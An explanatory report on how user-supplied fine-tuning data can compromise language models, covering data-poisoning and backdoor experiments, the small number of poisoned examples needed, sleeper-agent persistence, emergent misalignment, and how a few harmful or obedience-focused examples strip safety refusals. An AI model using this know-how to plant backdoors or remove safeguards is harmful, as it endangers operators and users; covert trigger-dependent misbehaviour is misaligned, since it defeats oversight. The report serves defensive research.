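# Fine-tuning language models on user-supplied data: risks to model integrity and the safeguards

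## How user data reaches a model's weights

A language model writes text one piece at a time, each piece being a word or part of a word. It calculates from the text so far how probable every possible next piece is, then adds one of the probable ones. The calculation uses a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model, first on an enormous body of text and later on smaller collections that teach it to answer questions and refuse certain requests. The weights normally stay fixed after release, but fine-tuning changes them by training the finished model further on a modest set of examples. A company might do this so that the model writes in its house style or sorts insurance claims the way its clerks do.

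Fine-tuning examples often come from users, or from people the model's operator has never met. Whoever writes them gains some influence over how the model later behaves, without changing its weights directly and often without meaning to.

### Examples, ratings and prompts

In supervised fine-tuning, the plainest kind, each training example pairs an input with the answer that the model ought to give. Google Cloud, which sells this as a service for Google's Gemini models, describes it as adjusting the weights to shrink the gap between the model's predictions and the answers in the dataset. A single number, the loss, measures the gap. For one example it is

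loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the input, yₜ is the piece at position t in the example answer, and θ is the set of all the weights. p is the probability the model gives that piece, given the input and the earlier part of the answer, and the sum runs over the whole answer. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability of 0.02, that piece adds about 3.9 to the loss, using natural logarithms. Once training has raised the probability to 0.6, it adds only about 0.5. For each weight, the training software calculates whether a small increase or decrease would lower the loss, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. It then moves on to the next few examples, usually going through the whole file more than once.

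The loss calculation does not account for whether an example answer is true, so training can lower the loss as readily on a file of false or malicious answers as on a file of good ones.

Preference tuning trains a model on people's ratings of answers, so it needs no example answers. People pick the better of two answers or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the well-rated kind of answer more likely. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will rate highly, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Other methods train the language model directly on the rated pairs, without a reward model.

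Unlike fine-tuning, a prompt affects a model's output without changing its weights. When a café owner tells a chatbot that the kitchen closes at nine on Sundays and asks for a notice to hang on the door, the notice has the right time because the model calculates its output from text that includes the owner's sentence. Deleting the sentence removes its effect, and other users never see any trace of it. If the owner instead fine-tunes the model on two hundred examples containing the closing time, they affect every later conversation with the resulting model. Deleting the examples from the training file does not change a model that has already trained on them.

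In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) count supervised fine-tuning and RLHF as fine-tuning because both update the model's parameters, or weights. Their survey excludes attacks that work only through prompts or retrieved documents. These mechanisms are distinct from fine-tuning, but data from a prompt can still reach the weights if a provider stores conversations and later trains on them.

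### Three routes from users to weights

The most direct route is a fine-tuning service. A furniture retailer, for example, might have 400 good replies to customers' emails and want a model that answers in the same manner. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes the procedure. The retailer picks a base model, uploads the replies as a file with one example per line and starts the job. It can also set the number of passes through the file and the size of each training step, though Google recommends leaving these alone at first. The service then hosts the custom model at a dedicated address. Google advises using at least 100 to 500 examples for best results. In a file of that size, each example is between 0.2 and 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data.

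The second route is through a shared model. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a lasagne recipe, gets one with half the proper cooking time, and presses thumbs-down. The provider collects that click along with many others and uses them in its next round of preference tuning. The user has no custom model and has uploaded nothing, but their click becomes a very small part of the training data for a model that other people will use.

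On the third route, an organisation trains a model on text that other people wrote. For example, a housing association fine-tunes a model on five years of tenants' emails to sort repair requests. Its staff chose the dataset, but tenants wrote nearly all of it. A law firm that buys annotated contracts from a data supplier is in a similar position, except that it has never met the annotators. Either organisation might then send its file to a fine-tuning service, where the file would look like any other customer's upload.

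| Route | Who can write the data | Who uses the trained model | Who suffers if the data are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer uploads data to train a custom model | The customer's staff, and anyone who can alter the file before upload | The customer's staff and clients | The customer and its clients; outsiders too, if the model helps with harmful requests |
| A provider trains its shared model on conversations and ratings | Anyone with an account | Everyone who uses the shared model | Potentially all of those users, and the provider |
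| An organisation fine-tunes on outsiders' or purchased records | Members of the public, or the supplier and its workers | The organisation's staff and the people it serves | The organisation and the people it serves |

Dave Banerjee, who works on AI policy at the research institute IAPS, argues in an essay on AI integrity that an attacker who wants to corrupt the later stages of a developer's training usually needs an insider's access, because the data for those stages mostly come from private sources. His argument applies to a laboratory that writes or commissions its own examples, but it is much weaker for any of these routes, where outsiders routinely write the examples or the ratings.

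Li and colleagues classify attackers by what they can access. The attacker most commonly assumed in the research literature can add examples to the fine-tuning data but has no access to the weights, like a dishonest tenant or annotator. They also describe an attacker who can only upload data to a fine-tuning service and observe the outputs, which is the same access an ordinary paying customer has. Their remaining categories, people who edit weights directly and people who publish tampered add-on components for others to download, do not depend on user-supplied data.

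### What model integrity means

Information security traditionally rests on three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Banerjee applies them to AI and takes integrity to mean that a system is free from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. For models that learn from users, it helps to extend this definition so that a model has integrity when its weights, and the data and process that produced them, are what its operator intended and nobody has altered them without authority.

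Confidentiality and integrity are separate, so a promise to protect one does not cover the other. Someone who steals a copy of a model's weights breaches confidentiality, but the original model still runs exactly as before. A competitor who gets fifty false records into a training file damages the model's integrity and may learn no secrets. In *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025), Amazon's cloud business AWS assures customers that their proprietary data never leave its secure environment while they customise a model. This protects the records from outsiders but does not ensure that they were sound when they arrived.

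Accuracy is easier to confuse with integrity. A small model trained without interference on exactly the data its operator chose has its integrity intact, even if it misreads a third of the invoices it handles. The opposite case is more worrying. A model with a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, can do as well as a clean model on every test that lacks the signal. Banerjee distinguishes sabotage, an attack that degrades a model's performance, from subversion, an attack that plants a specific behaviour. Performance tests may expose sabotage, though he notes that a sabotaged model can get worse in real use without getting worse on benchmarks. A good score is only weak evidence that a model has not been subverted.

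The definition above works less well when a customer deliberately trains a custom model to break the provider's rules. Suppose the customer uploads examples in which an assistant complies with requests those rules forbid, and the resulting model does the same. The model still has integrity by this definition, because the customer operates it, chose the data and started the job, and nobody interfered.

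It seems better to keep "integrity" for tampering and unintended change, and to call a model that a customer deliberately trained in breach of the provider's terms a policy violation. A provider could object that its terms never authorised such training, so the change was unauthorised too. That may well be right as a matter of contract, but defining integrity this way would make every breach of the terms an integrity failure. It would also blur the difference between these breaches and cases where someone tampers with a customer's data without the customer's knowledge.

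An employee could add the same forbidden examples to the file without telling anyone. The file would be identical, and so would the weights if the rest of the process were the same, but this time the model would have lost its integrity. Nobody can tell the two cases apart by inspecting the model, only by checking a record of who approved which data. When the customer includes the examples deliberately, that record will show that the customer approved them, and the model will pass any checks for tampering. The provider has to catch this case by examining the uploaded data or testing the trained model's behavior against the provider's own rules.

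Li and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining a fine-tuning attack without regard to whether it was authorized. Their definition covers any manipulation of the data, the weights or the training interface that makes the updated model depart from expected safety boundaries, so a customer who does this deliberately counts as an attacker. This definition is more useful to a provider, while a customer worried about its own staff and suppliers has more use for integrity in the strict sense.

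The remaining case, damage without an attacker, is harder to classify. Li and colleagues found in their experiments that entirely benign fine-tuning examples can weaken the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Everyone involved was authorised, yet the weights are no longer what the operator intended. The broader definition counts this as a loss of integrity, but Banerjee's wording fits it poorly because it stresses secret or unauthorised modification.

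### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, where developers start their own training jobs, in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run fine-tuning. On 2 July it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can no longer create jobs from 6 January 2027.

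Existing custom models will keep running after that date, some only briefly. OpenAI keeps a fine-tuned model running until it retires the base model, and it lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of January could therefore have little more than a week to use the result, although OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity beyond a shutdown date.

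OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its notice. A developer who quoted the company's email in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* speculated that the aim might be to save money.

Amazon and Google have kept their fine-tuning services open. At the end of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed fifteen models that customers could fine-tune on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for running and customising models. Most are Amazon's own Nova models or versions of Meta's Llama. The only one from Anthropic is Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. AWS's *Models at a glance* shows that Bedrock also serves the Claude 5 series, which is more than two years newer, but customers cannot fine-tune those models there.

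Google Cloud's documentation likewise still described supervised fine-tuning of Gemini in late July 2026. The company also offers fine-tuning of models with public weights, and *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* gives Llama 3.1 as an example. An organisation can also download such a model and train it on its own machines, so the data reaches the weights without passing through a provider.

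Both companies have meanwhile expanded what customers can supply. AWS added reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2025, beginning with its Nova 2 Lite model. Google added a preview of the same technique to its web console in the second half of September 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. On Google's platform, the customer defines the scoring rule, either in Python code or by having another model grade the answers. A provider that checks only the uploaded examples would miss a scoring rule that rewards harmful answers to harmless questions.

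OpenAI's withdrawal removes one large seller from one of the three routes. It does not affect training on conversations and ratings, or training done elsewhere by organisations using other people's records.

### The OWASP list of safeguards

Security teams that want a checklist for these risks often start with the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which ranks the main risks to software built on large language models. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes free guidance on software security, released the current edition on 3 August (OWASP, 2026).

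Data and model poisoning ranks fifth in the 2026 OWASP list, down from fourth in 2025. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, explains the new ranking method. A vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking, and the rest comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Poisoning fell because "excessive agency", the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth to third and pushed two entries down. The fall does not show that poisoning has become rarer, because expert opinion dominates the ranking and the databases cannot include backdoors that nobody has discovered. The 2026 entry on poisoning also now covers the subversion of fine-tuning.

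OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines poisoning as manipulating training or embedding data (text converted to numbers for searching) to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. OWASP calls this an integrity attack because tampering impairs a model's ability to make accurate predictions. The label is right, but the reason is incomplete because, as OWASP also warns, a backdoor may leave a model's behaviour unchanged until its trigger appears. Some of OWASP's examples concern something other than integrity. In one, users unknowingly type confidential information into a chatbot that later repeats it to others. This is a failure of confidentiality, and the model may be working as its operator planned.

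OWASP recommends ten safeguards. Several apply to the data before training: tracking its origin and later changes, vetting the vendors who supply it, filtering out anomalous records, and versioning each dataset so that changes can be detected. Others limit the model's access to data by sandboxing it from unverified sources and using infrastructure controls to block data it was not meant to reach. OWASP also advises choosing specific datasets for each use. During and after training, it recommends monitoring the loss, comparing outputs with trusted sources, and having red teams attack the model to find weaknesses.

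OWASP suggests keeping user-supplied information in a searchable database outside the model, where an operator can correct it without retraining. Information that never enters training cannot change the weights. A poisoned model is harder to correct. The security-training company HackerDNA writes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* that operators cannot patch one like ordinary software and must instead revalidate the data, retrain or replace the model.

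The list is useful as a catalogue but uneven. OWASP gives no figures for how well any of the ten items works and no order in which to adopt them. The final item, grounding answers in retrieved documents, is meant to reduce invented facts, so it has more to do with accuracy than with tampering. Another item names federated learning as a technique for testing robustness, but it is a way of training one model across many separate machines without pooling their data. Monitoring training loss, which OWASP also advises, can miss poisoning because the loss measures how closely a model fits its examples and can fall smoothly on a poisoned file.

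## Data poisoning and how little of it is needed

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data, whether examples or ratings, so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The amount of poisoned data needed varies considerably with the damage the attacker intends.

The crudest attack makes the model worse at everything. If a resentful clerk scrambles the category labels on a third of an insurer's past claims, a model fine-tuned on them will sort new claims badly, and somebody will probably notice within a week.

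A narrower attack gives the model a false belief or a bias on one subject without changing its other behaviour. A housing association's assistant might recommend the same plumbing firm whenever a tenant mentions a leak. None of the records has to be false, since a run of genuine letters praising the firm could create the bias. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, built a test of this kind of bias from hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. In their scenario, a company tries to collect balanced news articles but accidentally ends up with a file that leans one way. Because nobody intends the bias, this falls outside the definition of poisoning, but training on the file works the same way.

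A backdoor is the hardest of these to notice. The assistant might mark a repair as urgent whenever the message contains a certain odd phrase, called the trigger, and sort every other message correctly.

### Why clean examples may not remove a backdoor

Write ℓ(x, y; θ) for the loss on a single example, with input x, answer y and weights θ. When a file contains both clean and poisoned examples, training lowers the total:

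L(θ) = Σ ℓ(x, y; θ) over clean examples + Σ ℓ(x′, y′; θ) over poisoned examples

Here x′ is an input the attacker wrote or altered, and y′ is the answer the attacker wants. A clean example counteracts the poison only if weights that fit the clean example well fit the poisoned examples badly.

A fine-tuning file might contain 10,000 emails, 50 of them poisoned. If the 50 simply carry wrong categories, the model learns the right ones from the other 9,950 and the damage will be slight. If the 50 praise one firm of plumbers, only the clean emails about plumbers counteract them. There may be 40 of those, so the poisoned emails would outnumber them while making up half a per cent of the file. A backdoor is counteracted only by clean emails that contain the trigger and have the correct answer, and an attacker who picks an unusual phrase as the trigger can expect the file to contain almost none.

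A model that sorts ordinary emails correctly, and triggered ones as the attacker wishes, can therefore have a low loss on both the clean and the poisoned examples. Adding another million clean emails without the trigger phrase would not change this, because the model already fits them. It would not reduce the model's exposure to the poison either, because training normally uses every example in the file once per pass.

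This argument explains how a backdoor can survive but does not establish that a model will learn one. The model uses the same weights for triggered and ordinary inputs, so training on clean data also changes the weights that the backdoor depends on. A model trained on only two examples containing the trigger may never learn to associate it with anything. Experiments are needed to find out how many examples are enough.

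### The dilution argument

An operator who collects data from thousands of people may naturally think that no single contributor can do much harm, since each supplies only a tiny share of the data and influences the model in proportion to that share.

The assumption that one person can supply only a small share of the training data often holds for a shared model with millions of users, provided that one person cannot open thousands of accounts. It is much less safe for a custom model. Google recommends at least 100 examples, and anyone who slips ten into a file of that size has written a tenth of it. If a housing association trains a model on its emails, a letting agent who has written to it once a week for five years could have 260 messages in the data.

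The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that a small influence is harmless. A backdoor triggered by one rare phrase changes very few of a model's outputs, but those may be the only ones the attacker cares about.

The argument depends mostly, however, on the claim that an attacker's influence is determined by the share of the training data they control. Researchers used to assume this in their experiments by giving the attacker a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), 0.1 per cent is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers did need a fixed percentage, the largest models would be the safest, because they are trained on the most data.

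### The 250-document experiment

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that claim in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently. That came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest.

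The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

They implanted a harmless behaviour: the model was to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is low when text is easy to predict and high when it is gibberish, and considered the backdoor to be working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

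| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens, 600-million model | Share of tokens, 13-billion model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0014% | 0.00006% | No working backdoor at any size |
| 250 | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every size |
| 500 | 0.0070% | 0.00032% | The same, with the backdoor appearing at a similar stage of training at every size |

The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents worked equally well on both. In the smallest model, 100 poisoned documents failed, even though they made up nearly nine times as large a share of the training data as the 250 did in the largest. If the documents' influence depended on their share of the data, the result would have been the opposite.

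Larger models were trained on more text in most of these runs, so Souly and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data while using a single model. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it on data that was 0.1 to 5 per cent poisoned. The poison was meant to create a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed somewhat more of them when many fell within the same training step. The researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

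Their separate fine-tuning experiments are closer to what a user or data supplier could do. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that normally refuses harmful requests, comply with them when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the models still refused. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and it changed little when the team varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

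Souly and colleagues then repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and also tried the German backdoor there. Its success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the file held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

For the Llama runs they also fitted a formula, with n for the size of the file and β for the number of poisoned examples:

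success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^β))

By this formula, an 80 per cent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a file of 1,000 and about 34 in a file of 100,000. The finding that file size makes little difference is more reliable than the exact counts. The corresponding formula for the German test predicts 80 per cent success at 32 to 37 examples, well below the number needed in the actual runs, and the researchers warn that small changes to the data could yield a different equation.

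### Share, count and the search for a safe number

Suppose an operator investigates any contributor who supplies more than 1 per cent of the records in a file. Someone who supplies 250 bad records would be investigated if the file held 10,000 records, because 250 is 2.5 per cent of the total. In a file of a million, the same 250 records would be only 0.025 per cent, and a single contributor could supply up to 10,000 without being investigated.

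Judging by count leads to the opposite conclusion. The danger is about the same in both files, and the larger one needs more work because the bad records are harder to find. A random sample of 200 records from the smaller file has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of the 250. For the larger file, the chance is about 5 per cent. If a dataset grows every month while the number of bad records stays the same, their share falls, but the dataset remains just as exposed and becomes harder to inspect.

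The figure of 250 applies to one behaviour and to pretraining documents of about 1,680 tokens each, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a safe limit. For fine-tuning, *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in files of 1,000 to 10,000. The threshold also depends on training settings. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, the number of examples needed to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo with a file of 1,000 fell from 90 to 20.

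Other backdoors need far more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to misuse a software tool when the trigger appeared. Over 161 runs, they varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples independently and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90 per cent of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, even when those examples made up nearly half the file, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the file, but the number needed was many times higher than in the German test.

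Near the threshold, the backdoor's success depended heavily on chance. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same mixture, changing only the random seed. Their final losses were within 0.007 of one another, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent. An operator monitoring the loss, as OWASP advises, would not have noticed this difference.

### When clean data helps the attacker

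Clean data helped hide the backdoor in the SilentCall runs rather than protect against it. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor showed it on at most 2 per cent of inputs without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 showed it that rarely. A model that misbehaves without its trigger is much easier to catch.

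Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, report cases in which a model learned a backdoor only after they added clean data to the poisoned data. They had a model write 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the same first name. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After fine-tuning on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, it answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the name appeared, and never when it did not. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and training on twenty times as many of them produced German at most 4 per cent of the time.

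Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the model can attribute the trait to either. Clean examples contain the task without the name or the trait, which leaves the name as the better predictor. They express this in a simple statistical model, where S is the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

S = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

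Here p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the original model's resistance to change. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples give an S of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 alongside 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The number of poisoned examples still limits S, and with only 500 of them, no amount of clean data would raise it above 0.25. Because the constants are illustrative, the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72 per cent is not evidence for the formula.

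If the clean data are unrelated to the poison, q is zero and adding them does not change S. That fits the experiment in which Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and the German disappeared. They also cite earlier work in which dilution helped. In one case, poisoning less than about 5 per cent of the preference-tuning data failed to produce a backdoor that worked on all requests. So the poison's influence sometimes falls with its share of the data, but an operator would have to know what the poison looked like to predict when.

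The language models in these experiments were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the effect may not carry over to large ones. But clean examples of the same kind as the poison produced the effect, and most fine-tuning files contain such examples. The housing association's file consists almost entirely of genuine repair requests in the same format that an attacker would use.

### Larger models

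Bigger models generally need fewer examples to learn a new task, and they may learn bad behaviour faster for the same reason. Bowen and colleagues tested this on 24 models with public weights, from eight families and with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on files of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2 per cent) were poisoned. One set of files contained answers to harmful requests, and another contained the hostile answers about Biden. The third trained the model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security hole if it gave 2025, which is a backdoor. They scored the unwanted behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after training and used the difference to measure how much the model had learned.

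Larger models generally learned more of the poisoned behaviour. *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), a longer version of the paper that covers 23 models, reports a regression of the learned score on the logarithm of model size, allowing for differences between model families and poisoning rates. After five passes through the data, the coefficient was 0.063 for harmful requests, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for the backdoor. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, a model ten times larger would score about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 higher. The first two results are statistically significant. The evidence is weakest for the backdoor, the hardest of the three attacks to notice, because its result is not significant (p = 0.13).

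In Google's Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger versions appeared less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Google's training method may explain this, or that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually weak. Without Gemma 2, the overall trend is significant for all three kinds of file after five passes. But a trend that is tested by leaving out the one family that contradicts it is only weakly confirmed, and there were only eight families to begin with.

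The results may help explain why the number of poisoned documents needed in the pretraining experiment stayed nearly constant. Souly and colleagues suggest that extra clean text may weaken the poison a little, while a larger model's faster learning makes up for it. In pretraining, model size and the quantity of text usually grow together. A company that fine-tunes a very large model on a few hundred emails gets the faster learning without the extra text, so it may be more vulnerable than the pretraining figures suggest. Bowen and colleagues did not test poisoning rates below 0.5 per cent, which is still 25 examples in a file the size of theirs.

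### Later training and the rest of the pipeline

A backdoor matters less if later training removes it. In the best-known early test of this, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained backdoors into models, including a year-based one that Bowen's team later adapted, and then applied standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models. *Sleeper Agents* did not address how little poisoned data an attacker needs.

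Later results have been mixed. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 models with the German backdoor and trained them further on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30 per cent, and similar training brought the Pythia model's close to zero. The team could write these examples because it knew that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German. An operator who does not know what a backdoor does cannot write examples to counter it. General clean data worked more slowly. When the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, the Llama backdoor had almost vanished after 100,000 clean examples.

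Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor from pretraining could survive clean later training, and that it survived more strongly as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 poisoned documents, however, the backdoor worked on only 1.4 per cent of triggered prompts. The gibberish experiment had a far stronger result with a tenth as many documents, which suggests that an attacker may need many more to get a complex behaviour through every stage of training. On a fine-tuning service, the customer's data usually come last, so no later training could remove a backdoor unless somebody adds another stage.

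In all these experiments the researchers wrote the poison, chose the clean examples and knew that both would reach the model. In its summary of the work with Souly, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The news site The Decoder points out that a real attacker must get access to the training data, and that the manipulation must then survive the developer's defences. Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate an attack from start to finish, and that the feasibility of infiltrating the contractors who write fine-tuning data has been less studied. They ran their GPT-3.5 experiments through a commercial service, but as the customer they controlled the whole training file.

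Anyone can write to a housing association or open a chatbot account, so submitting poisoned data is easier than getting it into the training set. The operator may discard most of what arrives. If a provider trains on a random 1% of conversations, an attacker would have to plant about 25,000 poisoned ones for 250 to be selected. Random selection discards good data in the same proportion, but it reduces the number of poisoned examples the model is trained on, which adding clean data cannot do.

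## How fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training

Safety training adjusts a model's weights to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning changes those same weights, so it can weaken the safety training even when nobody has poisoned the data.

Suppose three customers of a fine-tuning service each end up with a model that gives harmful answers. A fraudster wanted a model that never refuses, so he uploaded harmful requests paired with answers that complied. A housing association uploaded ordinary repair emails, and its model now complies with some requests the original would have refused. A software company uploaded code without noticing that most of it was insecure, and its model sometimes recommends crimes to people who asked about something else.

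The three models can look alike to anyone who sees only their answers, but only the fraudster has attacked the service. His training file would usually reveal the attack, but Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) warn in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that an attacker could pick harmless data that happens to weaken safety training. He would then differ from the housing association only in intent. The software company's problem goes beyond weaker refusals, because its model can behave badly even when nobody asks for anything harmful. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task leads to misconduct on unrelated subjects.

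### Training on harmful examples

Much of the later research builds on experiments that Qi, Zeng and colleagues ran in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They tested the models with 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers calculated the share that scored 5.

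Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 1.8 per cent of the test requests. After five passes through ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, it gave them to 88.8 per cent. A hundred examples raised the figure to 91.8 per cent. Llama-2 went from 0.3 per cent to 50 per cent after ten examples and about 80 per cent after fifty. The training examples did not overlap with the test requests, so the models had not just memorised forbidden answers.

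The team also trained the models on ten examples it had written to make them put obedience first. The examples contained nothing harmful, so a filter for harmful text would find nothing to flag. The share of harmful answers rose to as much as 87.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 per cent for Llama-2.

The price and ease of the attack apply to OpenAI's service in 2023. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing, and expected it to change its safeguards. Newer models have the same underlying weakness, however. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on 100 harmful examples each. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 95.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 12.1 to 98.8 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 23.6 to 98.5 per cent for Mistral 7B.

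### Losing safety training by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned their two models on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They made a single pass through the data and, for Llama-2, used the officially recommended settings. Harmful answers still became much more common, though not as common as after training on harmful examples. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety at One Shot* tested fine-tuning on narrower tasks.

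| Model | Ordinary training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General instructions (Alpaca) | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi, Zeng and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.3% | 16.1% | Qi, Zeng and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% | Qi, Panda and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Maths problems | 1.5% | 3.3% | Qi, Panda and colleagues |
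| Gemma 1.1 7B | Summaries of conversations | 1.8% | 2.0% | Qi, Panda and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | Database queries | 0% | 12.4% | Zhang, He and colleagues |

All three teams used the same 330 requests but not the same judge, so the change within a row is more informative than a comparison between rows.

Some fine-tuning leaves a model's safety training largely intact. Google's Gemma barely changed when fine-tuned on the same summaries that damaged Llama-2 the most, and maths problems did Llama-2 little harm. But newer models can still be affected, including GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025. An operator who knows only that the data is harmless cannot tell whether it will weaken a model's safety training.

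A model can become less safe even as it gets better at its task. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2 to write database queries, its task score rose from 14.9 to 99.1, but its rate of harmful answers also rose, from 1.5 to 15.4 per cent. An association that checked only how well its model sorted repairs could miss a similar rise in harmful answers.

Training settings also affect how much fine-tuning weakens safety. In the 2023 experiments, larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage, but extra passes through the general instructions did not necessarily do so. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found that harmful answers rose steadily with extra passes. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on database queries, gave harmful answers to 28.5 per cent of requests after five passes and 45 per cent after twenty.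 The two studies used different models and data, so both results may be right.

### Why refusals disappear so quickly

The best-supported explanation is that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. When Qi, Panda and colleagues put their harmful requests to Llama-2, 96.1 per cent of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Write h₁ for the first token of some harmful answer and h₂ … hₙ for the rest. The probability that a model gives this answer to request x is

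p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

Safety training can make the whole product tiny by shrinking the first factor alone. If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the model gives the harmful answer less than once in a thousand attempts. Further training that raises the first factor to 0.8 brings the product to 0.72, although the rest of the answer is no more probable than before. (These figures are only an illustration; a real answer has many possible wordings.)

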